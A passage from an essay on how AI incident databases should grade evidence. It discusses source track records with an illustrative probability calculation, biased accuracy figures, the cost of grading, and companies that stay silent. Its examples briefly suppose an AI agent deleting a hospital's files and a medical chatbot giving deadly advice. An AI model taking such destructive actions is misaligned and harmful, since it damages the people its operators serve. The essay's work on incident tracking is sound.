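| Who benefits from the AI claim | The group, which looks more dangerous | Binance, if AI makes the theft seem harder to prevent | The lawyers, since a chatbot's error looks better than forgery |
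| Independent origins of the AI claim | One | One | Two: the admission and the text of the decisions |
| Counted as an AI incident? | No | Yes, but not as a theft that AI made possible | Yes |
| After a recheck | Retracted | Contribution still disputed unless new evidence appears | Unchanged |

A single grade would misrepresent the Binance case, because nobody seriously questions the theft but AI's importance to it is unsettled. The table also shows a weakness in the ladder, because a victim's word is enough to confirm AI involvement even when the victim has something to gain. Readers can see this if the database records the victim's interest and the number of origins.

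### How much should a source's record count?

An editor can use a source's past accuracy to estimate whether its next claim is true. All the numbers in the following example are illustrative. Suppose an editor expects three out of four claims by an unknown extortion group to be true, and gives this expectation the same weight as four checked claims. If the editor then checks n of the group's claims and finds that t are true, the chance that the next one is true is

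(3 + t) / (4 + n).

Now suppose the group publishes a sample of recent internal files. If true claims come with such a sample 60% of the time and false ones 5% of the time, the sample multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 12.

| The group's record | Chance the next claim is true | Chance after a convincing sample |
|---|---|---|
| No checked claims | 75% | 97% |
| 9 of 10 true | 86% | 99% |
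| 2 of 10 true | 36% | 87% |

A source's record matters a lot when there is no other evidence, but good evidence can largely make up for a bad record. Rating the source separately from the evidence, as the Admiralty code requires, helps avoid counting the source's past lies twice. Otherwise, an editor might mark down a group's files because the group has lied before, and a reader might then discount the entry for the same reason.

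A source that is usually right about one part of a claim may be unreliable about another, as with Qilin's claim to have taken 31 petabytes from one company. Similarly, an AI developer could be right about which accounts it banned and wrong about how much work its model did for the attackers.

The record can also be biased, because true claims are easier to confirm than false ones are to disprove. Suppose a group makes 200 claims and half are true. Victims confirm 30 of the true claims, and researchers expose five of the false ones. The group then appears truthful in 30 of 35 checked cases, or 86%, although half its claims were false. Editors should therefore publish the number of unresolved claims beside any accuracy figure.

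### Objections to stricter evidence

Strict grading could favour victims who have lawyers or whose cases interest a regulator. A bank customer who suspects that software wrongly refused her a loan has neither logs nor an official finding, so her complaint might stay at "claimed" forever. Poorly documented reports of civilian deaths in war have faced a similar problem. Responsible Statecraft (2022) reports that the military Coalition accused of killing civilians took further steps in only seven of 70 cases raised by Airwars, and that it almost always rejected allegations when Airwars could not specify which civilians had died and where.

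An entry can still reach "corroborated" without official help, for example if other customers describe the same treatment or a journalist tests the software. A database can also adjust its rules to local conditions. In Gaza, Airwars found that sources rarely name Israeli forces explicitly, so it grades a credible incident as "fair" if at least one source mentions a warring party. It still labels the attribution as a single-source claim, so readers know the evidence is thinner. These measures help groups of victims more than isolated ones. They are not adequate for one person with no documents and no other witnesses. In that case, the database can only list the complaint and state what evidence is missing.

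A database can check reports without delaying urgent warnings, such as those about a faulty medical chatbot whose advice could kill people during a six-month wait for confirmation. It can publish the allegation on the first day as "claimed" and raise the grade later. The "conditional" category in drug safety serves a similar purpose, and Airwars uses "weak" as a placeholder until more information arrives. This works as long as the grade stays attached to the entry. Many users download the data or read only the title, so the grade has to appear in both.

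Grading also takes editors' time. The AI Incident Database adds about 500 incidents a year. Giving each one six grades, at ten minutes a grade, would take 500 hours, or almost a third of one person's working year, not counting rechecks. That would be a burden for a small nonprofit, but a manageable one. The OECD's monitor adds roughly 11,000 entries a year at its recent rate, so grading them the same way would take six or seven full-time editors.

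Software could do some of this work. The AI agents used by Wang and colleagues found better sources and corrected dozens of details, though an AI reader can also make errors that its supervisors miss, as happened in the Hugging Face investigation. Checking a random sample would take less work. Agarwal and Nene recommend regular audits of incident databases for misreporting and misclassification. If ten of 100 randomly chosen entries had a serious error, the true rate would probably be between 5% and 18%. That is accurate enough to correct a headline total, but readers still wouldn't know whether a particular unchecked entry was true.

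The hardest objection is that a company can keep an incident's grade low by saying nothing. Suppose a user posts a screenshot of an AI agent deleting a hospital's files, and the developer and the hospital both refuse to comment. Under the ladder, the entry stays at "claimed" even if the report is true. Companies that investigate and admit their failures would then have more confirmed incidents than companies that stay silent, and a careless reader might conclude that the honest companies are more dangerous.

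Editors can reduce this effect by writing to the company and recording the date and the lack of a reply. They can also raise the grade without the company's cooperation if patients report cancelled appointments or a regulator finds that files are missing. Treating silence as an admission would be a mistake, because the organisations on 0APT's invented list had nothing to confirm.

But this kind of outside evidence mostly supports the claim that the event and the harm happened. Cancelled appointments can't show whether an agent, a technician or a failed disk deleted the files. A replication could show that an agent is capable of such a mistake, but not that one made it. When the only proof of AI involvement is in logs that the company won't release, no grading rule can replace them, and the objection can be adequately answered only if someone has the legal power to inspect those logs.
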